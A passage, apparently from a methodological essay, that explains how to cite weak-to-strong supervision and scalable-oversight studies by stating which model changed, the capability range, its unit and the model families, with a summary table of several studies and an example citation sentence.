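4. **In which families.** A result from one series of models may not hold for a pair from two developers.

The table applies these facts to studies whose results appear in the citations above.

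| Study | Which model changed | Range | Unit | Families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burns and colleagues, main grid | Both | About seven orders of magnitude | Pretraining compute | One OpenAI series |
| Kenton and colleagues, main experiments | Supervisor | Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 | None, only an approximate ranking | Google and OpenAI judges, Google debaters |
| Liu and Alahi, test of the gap | Supervisor | Up to near the student's ceiling of 74% | Classification accuracy | AlexNet supervisors, DINO student |
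| Engels and colleagues, four games | Both | 1103 to 1377 | Arena Elo | Five developers |
| Wen and colleagues, Sonnet 4 test | Student, along with the data, training system and measure | From 4 billion parameters to an unpublished size | PGR before, points after | Alibaba student before, Anthropic student after |

A citation can state all four facts in one sentence. In *The Oversight Game*, for example, Overman and Bayati could have described the study by Kenton and colleagues this way: "With Gemini Pro 1.5 debating, debate did not help Gemma 7B, the weakest of four judges from Google and OpenAI." The sentence gives no figure for the capability gap because Kenton and colleagues did not quantify it.
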